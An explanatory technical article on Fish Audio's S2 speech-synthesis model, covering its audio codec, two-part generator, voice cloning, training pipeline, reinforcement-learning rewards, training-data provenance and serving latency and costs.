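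44,100 samples per second ÷ 2,048 samples per frame ≈ 21.5 frames per second

A frame lasts about 46 milliseconds, which is shorter than most vowels. The codec represents each frame with ten audio tokens, so a second of speech becomes about 215 tokens instead of 44,100 samples.

Each token is the number of an entry in a codebook, a list of patterns that the codec learned in training. S2 uses ten codebooks because a single one would need an enormous number of entries to describe speech precisely. Each codebook after the first describes what the earlier ones left out. This method is called residual vector quantization, where "residual" means what is left over.

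A real frame is a long list of numbers, but the method also works with just one. Suppose the codec has to describe the value 7.3 with three codebooks of three entries each:

| Codebook | Entries | Value to describe | Nearest entry | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 5, 10 | 7.3 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Second | −2, 0, 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Third | −0.4, 0, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The codec stores only the positions of the chosen entries, which are 2, 3 and 3. To decode them, it looks up the entries and adds them: 5 + 2 + 0.4 = 7.4. The result is off by 0.1, whereas the first codebook alone was off by 2.3. The three codebooks contain nine entries but can produce 27 values, and with more codebooks the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of entries. Ten codebooks of 1,000 entries each would hold 10,000 entries and allow 10³⁰ combinations.

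The developers trained S2's codec to use the first token of each frame, which comes from the first codebook, to predict the internal activity of w2v-BERT 2.0, an existing network that had already learned to represent speech. As a result, the first token carries mostly linguistic content, such as which speech sound comes next. The other nine add progressively finer acoustic detail. The division is imperfect, but it lets the generator treat the first token almost like text.

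The codec is a 446-million-parameter network based on the earlier Descript Audio Codec, which reduced sound 512-fold. According to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, the developers added layers that reduce it by another factor of four, for a total of 2,048. They also replaced the part that turns tokens back into sound with one based on EVA-GAN, a sound generator that Liao and two co-authors had published in 2024.

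The codec never uses later sound to encode or decode earlier sound, so playback can begin before the generator has finished the sentence. The codec also limits the quality of the speech, because the generator cannot restore details of a voice that the ten tokens cannot represent.

### The two-part generator

The generator consists of a large network that predicts the first token of each frame and a small one that fills in the other nine. Fish Audio calls them Slow AR and Fast AR. AR stands for autoregressive, which means each step's output becomes part of the next step's input.

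The large network has 4 billion parameters and started out as Qwen3-4B, a text model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fish Audio added 4,096 new tokens to its vocabulary, one for each entry in the codec's first codebook, so the network can predict a speech sound the same way it predicts a word. The small network has about 400 million parameters in four layers.

They produce each frame like this:

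1. The large network processes the prompt and all the frames so far, and selects the first token of the new frame. It also passes on its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has worked out at this point.
2. The small network takes the hidden state and the first token, and predicts the second token. It then uses the second to predict the third, and continues until the frame has ten.
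3. The model combines all ten tokens into a single input for the large network, which starts on the next frame.

To combine the tokens, the model looks up an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token inside the network. All the lists have the same length, so the model can add them position by position. With lists of only two numbers, (1, 3) and (2, −1) would add up to (3, 2). The full sum is:

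xₜ₊₁ = eₜ + E₀[q₀] + E₁[q₁] + E₂[q₂] + … + E₉[q₉]

Here q₀ to q₉ are the ten tokens of frame t, and E₀ to E₉ are the tables that contain their embeddings. The term eₜ is a second embedding of the first token, taken from the large network's own vocabulary, so that token is represented both as something like a word and as part of a sound. The result, xₜ₊₁, is the large network's input for the next frame.

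The sum matters because it lets a frame of ten tokens take up only one place in the sequence. In Fish Audio (2026), Liao explains that laying all the tokens in one line would make the sequence ten times as long. For ten seconds of speech:

- With the sum, the large network takes 10 × 21.5 = 215 steps.
- With all tokens in one line, it would take 215 × 10 = 2,150 steps.

The small network still runs ten times per frame, or 2,150 times in total, but it is only a tenth the size of the large one. If the computation per step is proportional to the number of parameters, the two-part design needs about a fifth as much computation as the single line.

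The saving is even larger for attention, in which the large network compares each position with all the earlier ones. This takes about 23,000 comparisons for 215 positions, but would take about 2.3 million for 2,150.

Short sequences also leave room for longer recordings. In the last part of its main training, S2 learned to handle sequences of up to 16,384 positions, enough for more than 12 minutes of audio, minus the space for the text and the reference audio. If all the audio codes were in a single line, the same number of positions would hold only 76 seconds.

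The small network produces the fine acoustic detail, but it receives information about the reference audio only through the hidden state. The developers later named this as a weakness when they explained why they had replaced the design in Drama 3.

### Cloning from reference audio

To clone a voice, S2 uses the codec to turn the reference recording into tokens and puts them in the system prompt, the part of the input before the user's text. The prompt also contains a transcript of the recording. The open-source server program vLLM requires both the recording and the transcript for cloning, according to vLLM's *fishaudio/s2-pro*. The transcript presumably helps the network match the sounds in the recording to words.

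The network then generates the new sentence as speech that fits what came before it. S2 continues in the same voice, much as a language model given a page of Victorian prose tends to continue in the same style. A ten-second recording takes up about 215 positions, plus a few for its transcript.

S2 doesn't need retraining to imitate a new voice because its parameters stay the same. One copy of the model can speak in one person's voice for one request and in another's for the next, with only the prompt changing. A "voice model" in the company's voice library could therefore be little more than a stored recording and its transcript. Developers who want a closer match can still retrain the model on more recordings, using code that Fish Audio released with S2.

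Fish Audio's release notes for S2, *fishaudio/fish-speech v2.0.0-beta*, recommend 10 to 30 seconds of reference audio, but the company now advertises five seconds. A short clip may capture the general sound of a voice, but it contains fewer speech sounds and usually only one mood, so the network has to predict how the person would sound when shouting or laughing.

For a dialogue, the prompt includes a recording of each person. Each voice has a number, and the script marks who speaks each line. Because S2 generates all the lines in one pass, it can fit an answer to the tone of the question.

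Nothing in the process depends on whose voice it is. The codec encodes a stranger's recording in the same way as the user's own.

### Directions in the text

Users can direct S2 by writing tags in square brackets at the point where the delivery should change:

"I hid the key [whisper] under the mat."

The model should say the first four words normally and then start to whisper. It processes the tag as ordinary text, along with the rest of the sentence, before it generates any sound. When it reaches "under", the tag makes tokens that sound like whispering more likely. The tag affects both the large network's choice of first token and the hidden state that the small network uses to work out the acoustic detail.

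S2 learned the connection from transcripts that had similar notes at the points where people laughed, sighed or changed their tone. It accepts free wording because those notes are in plain language. The Fish Audio download page suggests "[whisper in small voice]" and "[professional broadcast tone]", and mentions more than 15,000 tags. The model can presumably also handle unfamiliar wording because Qwen3-4B had already learned word meanings from text.

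In Fish Audio's own test, about one in eight tags in English and about one in sixty in Chinese failed to take effect where they should. These figures are rough because an AI model rated the results, and its ratings matched those of human experts on only 76% of a sample.

S2 also has no closing tag, so the user in the example above can't mark exactly where the whispering should stop. They can only add another direction and hope the model follows it. Drama 3 and S3 Pro solve this with paired tags, which go before and after the words they apply to.

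People moving from S1 have to replace the round brackets in their scripts because Drama 3 reads text in round brackets aloud. With an old script, the generated voice could say the word "angry" instead of sounding angry.

### What Drama 3 changed

S2 handles each request independently. A director who dislikes a take must change the text and generate it again, which may also lose the parts that were good. Drama 3 can keep earlier takes in its prompt and revise them based on notes. For example, a director might write "[slower and less cheerful versus previous]" to get a new version of the same line.

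The notes help only modestly. In the *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, three rounds of notes raised the share of takes with the intended emotion from 55.5% to 58.2% and the share with the intended speaking style from 76.5% to 81.8%.

Drama 3 can also replace part of a recording, which its developers call infilling. Suppose a museum has recorded "We open at nine on Sundays" and now opens at ten. The prompt contains the new text and the recorded sound before and after "nine". The model generates only the word "ten", in a voice and rhythm that should fit the sound on both sides. Fish Audio added infilling to its API on 18 November.

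The model has several other abilities that S2 lacked:

- It can create voices for a scene from written descriptions, such as "old fisherman, hoarse, impatient", without any reference audio.
- It can start speaking while the text is still arriving. It receives each piece of text together with the next one, so it knows whether the sentence is about to continue.
- It produces long texts line by line with a marker between lines. If it skips a sentence, it still starts the next line in the right place.

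The codec is the same as in S2, but the generator is new. Its large network comes from a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The network is divided into many small parts called experts and uses only a few at a time, so only about 3 billion parameters are active for each token. Three-quarters of its layers keep a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each position with all the earlier ones, so long sessions with many takes need less computation. The remaining layers make the full comparison, which lets the model retrieve exact details from the reference audio.

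The small network also changed in Drama 3. It has 13 layers, including a separate one for each of the nine acoustic tokens. Every layer has direct access to the reference audio and all previous frames, so fine details of a voice no longer have to pass through a single hidden state.

The developers also shortened the sum that feeds each frame back into the large network, so that it includes only the first two tokens. The other eight go straight to the small network. During training, the model receives real speech as input, but in use it receives its own output, which contains small errors. Feeding back fewer tokens exposes the large network to fewer of these errors.

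### Where generation goes wrong

According to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, models of this type commonly skip words, add words that are not in the text, and drift away from the voice in the reference recording. The developers used a final stage of training to reduce these faults.

All three faults are connected to how the model builds speech from its own output. It draws each token partly at random, which is why the same sentence sounds slightly different each time. An unlucky choice becomes part of the input for the next frame and can lead to more unlucky choices. S2 also infers which word comes next from the text and the sound so far, without a separate counter to keep its place, so a repeated phrase can make it jump ahead or go back.

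Drift is mainly a problem in long recordings, where the model's own speech makes up a growing share of the input relative to the reference audio. Fish Audio tested long passages of up to about three minutes, so the results are only weak evidence of how the model would perform on a whole audiobook chapter, which a user would usually have to generate in parts.

Software can catch some failures. In tests of Drama 3, the developers used automatic checks for silence, long stretches of noise and recordings that ran too long. They rejected and regenerated 1.8% of first attempts in English and 1.2% in Chinese. A video maker can do the same, but a voice agent may already have started speaking to the caller when the fault appears.

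Generated speech can also sound perfect but contain misread text, and a listener who doesn't have the text can't tell that a digit in a booking code is wrong. Human reviewers working for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that S2.1 Pro misread about one in five codes, file paths and email addresses, and about one in seven words whose pronunciation depends on context, such as "lead". S3 Pro cut these error rates to about one in eleven and one in thirty-four, respectively.

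People who run the model themselves can introduce faults. When engineers first ran S2 on SGLang, it produced garbled speech because SGLang calculated the positions of tokens more precisely than the software used in training. They fixed this by rounding the numbers. In another case, a different method of calculating attention made the model stop before the end of the text, so they had to switch back to the method used in training.

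## How the model is trained

Fish Audio trained S2 to predict recorded speech, one frame at a time, on more than 10 million hours of audio. Raw recordings are poor training data because they contain music, traffic and people talking over each other, and they lack labels for details such as sighs. Fish Audio's developers therefore built two other models, one to rate the quality of a recording and one to write a detailed transcript. They used both to prepare the data, and again at the end of training to score S2's speech.

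### Preparing the recordings

The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* describes three steps. Suppose the source is a cooking video in which two presenters talk over music:

1. Software strips out the music and the clatter of pans, finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into separate utterances.
2. The quality model scores each utterance for noise, recording quality, intelligibility and whether the voice stays the same throughout. Low scorers drop out, for example because both presenters spoke at once or some music remained.
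3. The transcription model writes down the words, including hesitations, and marks who is speaking. It also inserts notes such as "[inhale]", "[prolonged laugh]" or "[in a hurry]" where they apply.

The second step matters for voice cloning because S2 could learn to change voices mid-sentence if it were trained on utterances that switch from one speaker to another.

The quality model combines w2v-BERT 2.0, the network that also guided the codec's training, with a small network that produces the scores. It was trained on thousands of hours of speech that listeners had rated. The transcription model is a retrained version of Qwen3-Omni, an Alibaba model that accepts audio. An automatic method that used video produced its training labels, and people then checked the labels. Video presumably helps because a face can show whether a raised voice is angry or delighted.

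People therefore checked the material used to train the two helper models, which then processed the rest automatically. Doing it all by hand would have been impractical, since one person listening for 2,000 hours a year would need 5,000 years to hear 10 million hours once.

### Scale and languages

Each generation of the model has used far more audio than the one before. Fish Speech was trained on 720,000 hours, and Fish Audio (2025) reported over 2 million for S1. The company added notes on emotion, tone and speakers to only about 100,000 of those hours. S2's developers made such notes a standard part of preparing the data.

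Ten million hours of audio at 21.5 frames a second come to about 775 billion frames. S2 may have learned from fewer, because the developers describe the total as "raw audio" and don't say how much of it the quality model removed.

The reported number of languages also varies. The technical report gives about 80 languages and dialects, while Fish Audio's S2 announcement the same month gave about 50 languages. Counting dialects separately might explain some of the difference.

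The 10 million hours of training audio are spread unevenly across languages. Fish Audio's download page lists Japanese, English and Chinese in the top tier, seven languages including Korean, Spanish and Arabic in the second, and dozens of others without a ranking. Some languages had less than 1,000 hours, or under 0.01% of the total. The developers acknowledge that MiniMax and ElevenLabs still had an advantage in some of these languages. The total is therefore a poor guide to how well S2 speaks a language with little training audio.

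### Where the recordings came from

Fish Audio has not said where it got the recordings. Its developers call the human-rated speech "proprietary" and the fine-tuning data "internal", without naming any website, broadcaster, archive or licensing partner. The use of video for labelling suggests that some recordings came from videos. The developers do describe the sources for their own test of tags, which uses English dialogue from a research collection based on the television series *Friends* and Chinese lines from game characters.

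Other developers of speech data have disclosed more. *YODAS* (Li, Takamichi and colleagues, 2024) presented a public collection of more than 500,000 hours, named after its source, YouTube. *Emilia* (2025) published the software used to turn spontaneous speech from everyday sources into a collection of 101,000 hours. It avoided audiobooks because a model trained only on formal reading struggles to sound spontaneous, a concern that also applies to Fish Audio.

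S2's data is about 20 times the size of YODAS and 100 times that of Emilia. Fish Audio is very unlikely to have commissioned it, because even at $10 for each hour of finished speech, 10 million hours would cost $100 million, nearly twice what the company raised in July. Users' uploads can't account for much of it. If each of the two million voices in the voice library came with a full minute of reference audio, they would add up to about 33,000 hours, or 0.3% of the total. Most of the speech must have already existed in recordings such as videos, podcasts and broadcasts. It is not publicly known whether Fish Audio had permission to use it.

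Fish Audio has published S2's weights, but nobody can extract a list of the training recordings from them. A podcaster therefore can't find out whether S2 was trained on their programme, and a bank that licenses the model has to rely on whatever assurances Fish Audio gives in the contract.

### From the codec to fine-tuning

The developers trained the codec first, because the generator needs its tokens. They trained it against three other networks, called discriminators, which classified audio as either real recordings or codec output. One checked for faults in repeating patterns, such as the vibration of a voice, another in the balance of frequencies, and the third in high-pitched detail and timing. The codec improved over a million training steps by learning to produce audio that the discriminators classified as real.

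Pre-training then taught Qwen3-4B, a text model, to continue speech. The developers had to add thousands of audio tokens without damaging what the network had learned about language. They gave the new tokens random starting values with the same average and spread as those of the existing text tokens, so that the network would receive inputs similar to those it was trained on. They also changed the original text parameters more slowly than the new audio parts.

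Pre-training started with sequences of up to 8,192 positions and later increased the limit to 16,384. However, the developers give 8,192 as the maximum in the chapter on tests. The training description is more detailed, so it is probably right, but the tests do not cover long enough sequences to confirm it.

The developers fine-tuned S2 on a selected set of high-quality, labelled recordings to make its speech more expressive and easier to direct. They don't say how large the set was or who chose it.

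### The training loss

During pre-training and fine-tuning, S2 sees a real transcript and recording and has to predict each token from the ones before it. A number called the loss measures how wrong its predictions are, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. For a single token, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer:

| Probability given to the correct token | Loss |
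|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 4.61 |

A confident mistake therefore costs much more than mild doubt. The large and small networks each have their own loss, and the total is a weighted sum:

loss of the large network = −Σₜ mₜ λₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

loss of the small network = −Σₖ wₖ log P(qₖ | h, q₀, …, qₖ₋₁) ÷ (w₁ + … + w₉)

total loss = a × loss of the large network + b × loss of the small network

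In the first line, xₜ is the correct token at position t, which the large network predicts from everything before it. The factor mₜ is a switch, either 0 or 1, and λₜ is a weight the developers don't explain. In the second line, qₖ is one of the ten audio tokens in a frame, h is the hidden state the large network passes on, and wₖ sets how much each token counts. The weights a and b balance the two networks, but the developers haven't published their values.

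In pre-training, the weight wₖ is 1 for every token. The developers also train the small network to predict the first token, q₀, which it will later receive from the large network, so that it learns to extract information from the hidden state. In fine-tuning, they drop this exercise and give each successive token less weight, because the early acoustic tokens contribute most to how the speech sounds.

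The switch mₜ is 0 for the reference recording and the rest of the system prompt, and 1 everywhere else. S2 still takes in the recording and learns to use it, but its predictions of the recording itself don't count towards the loss. The developers say they masked the reference recordings to stop S2 from lowering its loss by memorising them.

The mask is only a partial safeguard. It covers a recording used as the reference, but S2 still has to predict the utterance that follows and could memorise it. The developers report no test of whether S2 can reproduce recordings from its training data.

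### Learning from scored attempts

Until this point, S2 has only continued real recordings. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, it generates several complete versions of the same line, with no correct recording to copy. Other models score the versions, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group. An older method, PPO, uses an additional large network to estimate how high a score to expect. That takes a lot of memory, especially with the long sequences that audio requires. GRPO uses the group's average instead:

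advantage of an attempt = its reward − the group's mean reward

Suppose S2 produces four versions of a line that receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean reward is 0.7.

| Version | Reward | Advantage | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | More likely |
| B | 0.7 | 0 | No push either way |
| C | 0.6 | −0.1 | Slightly less likely |
| D | 0.6 | −0.1 | Slightly less likely |

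In both networks, every token in a version gets the same advantage. If version C lost points because it skipped one word, training also discourages the words it pronounced well. Over many groups this mostly evens out, since well-pronounced words also appear in the higher-scoring versions.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's rewards are. S2's developers left this step out. If four practically identical versions got rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69, the division would give the best one an advantage of 1.4, not far below the 1.6 that version A would get for a much clearer win. Without the division, the advantages are 0.01 and 0.2, so S2 learns little from differences that hardly matter.

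### What earns a reward

The total reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

- Accuracy: the transcription model listens to the generated speech and checks it against the script. It uses its confidence in each token, so a slurred word can lose part of the score. Missed directions such as "[whisper]" bring an extra penalty, and giving a line to the wrong speaker brings a much larger one.
- Sound quality: the quality model marks down noise and artefacts, as it did when filtering the recordings.
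- Speaker similarity: a voiceprint model from outside the pipeline turns the generated speech and the reference audio into two lists of numbers. The score is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge.

The developers combined the scores to make it harder for the model to earn a high result while doing badly on one of them. For example, a clear reading in the wrong voice would score well on the first two but badly on the third, and a perfect imitation of the voice that left out half the sentence would score badly on accuracy.

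The scores are a weaker measure of delivery. The transcription model can detect whether S2 followed a direction, but none of the qualities the developers list would reward a lively reading of a line without directions. Too much weight on accuracy could even make the speech worse. Fish Audio warned in *We Blind-Tested Our TTS Against Every Major Competitor. Here Are the Results* (2026) that pushing word errors too low often makes a model over-articulate and sound robotic. The balance between the three scores therefore matters a great deal, but the weights are not public.

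S2 also pays a penalty for moving too far from the model that entered this stage. For each token, training compares the probabilities from the current model with those from the starting one, using a measure called KL divergence:

RL loss of the large network = −(A ÷ T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁) + β × KL divergence

Here A is the advantage, T is the number of tokens and β sets the strength of the penalty. The small network has a similar loss. Because of the penalty, training favors a change only if the added reward outweighs the added penalty. Otherwise, S2 might end up using some unnatural way of speaking everywhere because it happens to score well.

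The developers also limited the changes by freezing the existing parameters and training only small additions to some of the layers, a technique called LoRA. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, additions of the size they chose would contain 32,000 numbers instead of a million. The system can recover the starting model for the comparison just by swapping these additions, so it doesn't need a second full copy in the graphics card's memory.

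The total reward rose during this stage and then levelled off. That shows S2 learned to produce speech that scores higher, but people might not hear the difference. The developers published no comparison of S2 before and after reinforcement learning. S2 makes fewer mistakes than S1 in most of their tests, but that comparison can't isolate the effect of this stage, because S1 had also gone through reinforcement learning and was trained on about a fifth as much audio.

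### Using the same models to filter and to score

Fish Audio presents using the same two helper models to prepare the training data and to score S2's output as one of S2's main advances. Scorers trained separately may apply different standards from those used to prepare the data. For example, if S2 learned from natural conversation, full of breaths and hesitations, but the scorer learned from studio recordings, reinforcement learning would remove the breaths S2 had learned in pre-training. Using the same helpers at both stages keeps the standard for "good quality" and the meaning of "[sigh]" consistent.

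Fish Audio says that using the same quality model in both stages eliminates the mismatch between them "by construction", which overstates the case. The quality model was trained on real recordings with faults such as leftover music. In the last stage it scores synthetic speech, which can go wrong in ways that no human speaker does.

Using the same models to prepare the training data and to score S2 during reinforcement learning also repeats their errors in both stages. If the transcription model mislabels sarcastic lines as "[angry]" in the training data, S2 will learn to sound sarcastic when someone asks for anger. During reinforcement learning, the same model will make the same mistake and reward the sarcasm. A separate scoring model might catch the error. Similarly, if the people who rated recordings found a regional accent hard to understand, the quality model could discard speakers with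 that accent and later penalise S2 for imitating them. These cases are hypothetical, and the developers haven't published error rates for either model.

There is good evidence that the risk did little damage to the accuracy of the words. In standard English and Chinese tests, transcripts from other companies' models also showed very few errors in S2's speech. The evidence is weaker for emotion and other directions. The developers used their own pipeline to draft the tags in their test, although experts then corrected them, and the AI judge agreed only moderately with human experts. An independent set of recordings, with directions written by people who had never seen the pipeline's labels, would be a better check.

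### Training on users' preferences

In the anniversary essay, Fish Audio says, "We run post-training on real user preferences," and concludes that the model improves as people use it more. The usual way to train on preferences is to collect pairs of recordings, train a scorer to predict which one people prefer, and use its scores as rewards. Fish Audio has not published its method, but it has described how it collects users' choices.

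Fish Audio's website offers two versions of the speech for every request. In a ten-day experiment in March and April 2026, the company used people's choices to compare its models with rivals' and to provide an "internal reward signal" for developing its own. A choice counted if the user played both versions at least twice and then downloaded only one. Fish Audio collected more than 71,000 pairs, of which about 5,100 compared different companies' models and met its criteria. Most of the others probably came from Fish Audio's own models. Such pairs are useful for training because the text and voice are the same, so the choice depends mainly on the delivery. The company doesn't say how many of them met the listening and download conditions.

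A download is better evidence than a star rating because the user presumably wants to use the recording. But a download doesn't show what the user liked about it. One person may choose a version for its warmth and another for its correct pronunciation of a surname.

It is unclear which models have learned from these choices. The reward for sound quality in S2's training comes from the quality model and its human-rated recordings, although it has "preference" in its name. S1's developers also mentioned reinforcement learning from human feedback, without saying whose feedback it was. In April, the company described training on these choices as part of its plans, and by July as current practice. S2.1 Pro, released in between, is the model most likely to have been trained this way, but Fish Audio has published no training details that would confirm it.

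The company credits this training for how well its models handle accented English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. But S2 Pro had already beaten its rivals in Chinese and Japanese in the April experiment, when the company was still planning to train on preferences. The large amount of speech in those languages in the training data is at least as good an explanation.

The experiment excluded API users, so the choices came from people using the website, many of whom were presumably making videos or other recordings. Companies that build voice agents may care more about clearly spoken account numbers than about a moving performance. Customers whose contracts forbid Fish Audio to keep their data can't contribute recordings for this kind of training, and they include the banks and hospitals that the company most wants to win.

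## How speech is generated fast enough for live conversation

Most voice agents pass a caller's words through three models. One transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads it aloud. LiveKit advises developers in *Voice agent architecture* that the way they connect these models determines how fast and natural the agent is. People usually answer each other within about a quarter of a second, and a caller may start talking again after a longer silence.

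### The time budget of a reply

Suppose someone rings a dentist and asks, "Can I move my appointment to Thursday?" The silence that follows might break down like this:

| Step | Delay |
|---|---|
| Capturing, carrying and playing the sound | 200 ms |
| Making sure the caller has finished | 300 ms |
| Completing the transcript | 150 ms |
| Writing the first words of the reply | 350 ms |
| Generating the first sound | 100 ms |
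| **Total** | **1,100 ms** |

These numbers are illustrative, but the first falls within the range of 150 to 300 milliseconds given in Agora's *Optimize latency*. Agora carries live audio for other companies' apps, and the guide is based on its test data.

Text-to-speech accounts for only a small part of the silence before the agent replies. Cutting it from 100 milliseconds to 40 would shorten the silence by about 5%, while a slow model that needed 500 would stretch the silence to a second and a half. If the agent has to look up free appointments before it answers, the lookup adds more time.

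Meeting the budget also depends on overlapping the steps. S2 takes about two seconds to generate a ten-second reply, so the agent has to start playing the audio before it is complete. Fish Audio's *Voice agent loop* also tells developers to feed the language model's output into the speech model as it arrives, rather than waiting for the full text.

### Would a speech-to-speech model be faster?

A speech-to-speech model could replace the last three steps, which take 600 milliseconds in the example. If it began to answer after 350 milliseconds, the silence would fall to 850 milliseconds. The model could also respond to the caller's tone, most of which is lost in a transcript. One of Fish Audio's transcription models recovers a little of this by adding cues such as "[laughter]", which a developer can pass to the language model.

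The new model would still have to work out when the caller has finished speaking and look things up in other software. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on both problems, using recordings of real people who hesitate or correct themselves and tasks that require several requests to outside software.

As far as is publicly known, Fish Audio had not announced an audio-understanding model by early December 2026. Live 3, its November model, listens while it speaks and comes closest to the planned speech-to-speech model. According to Foroudian, in *Fish Audio voice agents for customer support*, it can react to interruptions and make short acknowledgements, and it spoke only English at launch.

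But the product built on Live 3 still seems to use the three-part chain. Foroudian notes that the product's call records list separate delays for speech recognition, the language model and text-to-speech. Fish Audio's *Pricing* lists a Google language model as the default and others from OpenAI and Anthropic that customers can choose instead. Live 3 probably manages the timing of the conversation while a text model decides what to say, so it isn't clear whether the promised speech-to-speech model has shipped.

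Fish Audio has tried the single-model approach before. Its *Fish Agent V0.1 3B* presented a small "voice-to-voice" model trained on 700,000 hours of audio.

Cao had said that Fish Audio concentrated on voice models and left the coordination of calls to other firms. The November product is a hosted platform that handles speech recognition, turn-taking and speech generation, so the company now competes with some of its own customers, such as Retell.

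### Streaming, batching and stored voices

S2's server sends sound in pieces while it is still generating the rest. *Faster IndexTTS-2* (2026) explains the method for a comparable system. Once the server has enough audio tokens for a short chunk, it decodes them and sends the sound, then repeats this for the next chunk. That system overlaps neighbouring chunks and fades one into the next to hide the joins. S2's codec suits this method because it can decode each chunk without needing later sound.

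The text can also arrive in pieces. Fish Audio's API holds incoming words until it has enough context to produce natural-sounding speech, although a developer can force it to start at once. Fish Audio's *Realtime streaming* describes two settings for balancing delay against natural-sounding speech, and the default gives the shortest delay.

Batching lets one chip serve several callers. S2's large network has 4 billion parameters, which take up about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The chip has to read them from memory for every frame, but it can use each read for all the requests in a batch. A new request joins as soon as there is room, without waiting for the whole batch to finish.

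The developers found that the generator spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. They therefore run the codec alongside it on the same chip, using computing power that would otherwise sit idle. vLLM can instead run the generator and codec on separate chips to serve more people at once.

The server also stores voices it has already processed. For each position in a prompt, S2 computes values that it uses in later steps. The values for the reference audio are the same whenever the prompt begins with that recording, so the server can keep them and process only the new sentence.

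SGLang, the server software, normally identifies a stored prompt by its text tokens. Two people reading the same sentence could produce many of the same first tokens and differ mainly in their acoustic tokens. Fish Audio changed the lookup to use both kinds, which should keep the server from mixing up the two voices.

According to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report*, the server could reuse stored results in 86.4% of cases on average, and in over 90% at peak. A clinic that uses one voice all day benefits on nearly every call, but someone trying a newly cloned voice has to wait for the server to process the recording.

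### What one chip can do

Fish Audio tested S2 on a single H200, a data-centre chip from Nvidia, and reported three results:

- The real-time factor (RTF), which is generation time divided by the length of the audio, was 0.195. Ten seconds of speech took 1.95 seconds.
- The time to first audio, the delay between sending text and receiving the first sound, was about 100 milliseconds. This figure relied partly on stored voices, so a new voice would take longer.
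- The server generated more than 3,000 "acoustic tokens" a second under heavy load while keeping the RTF below 0.5.

S2 produces its first sound sooner than Fish Speech did, but it generates audio more slowly. Liao and colleagues reported a first-sound delay of 150 milliseconds for Fish Speech in 2024, and an RTF of about 0.07 on an RTX 4090, a much cheaper chip. S2 runs a far larger network for each frame.

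The third result is hard to interpret because Fish Audio doesn't define the token it counted. It could be a whole frame or one of the frame's ten parts, and the capacity of the chip differs tenfold:

| | One of ten parts | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a second of speech | 215 | 21.5 |
| Seconds of speech generated per second | 14 | 139 |
| Requests in progress at an RTF of 0.5 | 7 | 70 |
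| Conversations, if each agent speaks half the time | 28 | 279 |

The chip can support more conversations than it has requests in progress because the speech for each request takes half as long to generate as to play. The last row is an upper limit because it assumes the agents take perfectly even turns.

The smaller numbers are more likely to be right. Elsewhere in the same report, "acoustic tokens" are the fine-detail parts of a frame. A test by SGLang's developers, who worked with Fish Audio, also points that way. They used the same type of chip:

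| Requests at once | RTF | Time to first audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.340 | 173 ms |
| 2 | 0.473 | 250 ms |
| 4 | 0.676 | 319 ms |
| 8 | 1.097 | 510 ms |

SGLang counted 63.3 tokens a second for a single request. At an RTF of 0.340, that is 21.5 tokens per second of audio, so each token here is a whole frame. With eight requests, the chip produced about 157 frames a second in total, or 1,570 parts. Fish Audio's figure of 3,000 tokens a second is about twice SGLang's if it counts parts and 19 times if it counts frames. Parts are the more plausible reading, though the larger gap is possible because SGLang's version still ran the small network for one request after another.

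The test also shows that delay grows with load. At eight requests the RTF was above 1, so the server produced speech more slowly than it would play, and callers would eventually hear gaps. A company running S2 on this version would have to limit each chip to fewer simultaneous replies or buy more chips.

### S2.1 Pro and the cost of a request

Fish Audio claims that S2.1 Pro generates more than 8,000 tokens a second on one H200, and The Next Web reports a time to first audio of about 70 milliseconds. The company attributes this speed to its rebuilt software, including custom code for FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Using 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data that the chip has to move. That would at most double the speed of a system limited by memory, so if both figures count the same kind of token, the rise from 3,000 to 8,000 tokens a second must have other causes too.

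Higher throughput cuts costs because the company pays for a chip by the hour, however much speech it produces. If an H200 costs $4 an hour and is always busy, an hour of speech costs:

| | One of ten parts | Whole frame |
|---|---|---|
| S2, at 3,000 tokens a second | 29 cents | 2.9 cents |
| S2.1 Pro, at 8,000 tokens a second | 11 cents | 1.1 cents |

Even the highest of these figures is well below the roughly $1.25 that Fish Audio estimates customers pay for an hour of speech through the API, which helps explain the free API access. Real costs are higher because chips are partly idle at night and the company needs spare capacity for busy periods. Fish Audio also gave the 8,000 figure without an RTF, so the figure doesn't show how many callers could get a prompt answer at that rate.

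### From the server to the telephone

The shortest delays that speech companies advertise usually exclude the time data takes to travel over the internet. Cao reports a median delay of about 40 milliseconds for S3 Pro when measured at Fish Audio's own servers, but 80 when measured over the internet from the western United States. In the same comparison, models from Cartesia and ElevenLabs took 235 to 275 milliseconds. Fish Audio published the comparison itself, and some of the difference may come from how far each company's servers were from the test location.

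Distance alone can add more delay than the median Cao reports, since a signal in optical fibre needs at least 90 milliseconds to travel from Frankfurt to California and back. Half of all requests also take longer than the median, and in a call with 20 replies, the caller is likely to remember the one that took a second.

On a telephone call, the network and the other steps in the chain add to the delay. With the illustrative budget above, a caller would still wait about a second for an agent using S3 Pro to reply, even though the speech model starts in 40 milliseconds. S3 Pro saves roughly a fifth of a second per reply over a rival that needs 250 milliseconds, but a faster language model could save as much.

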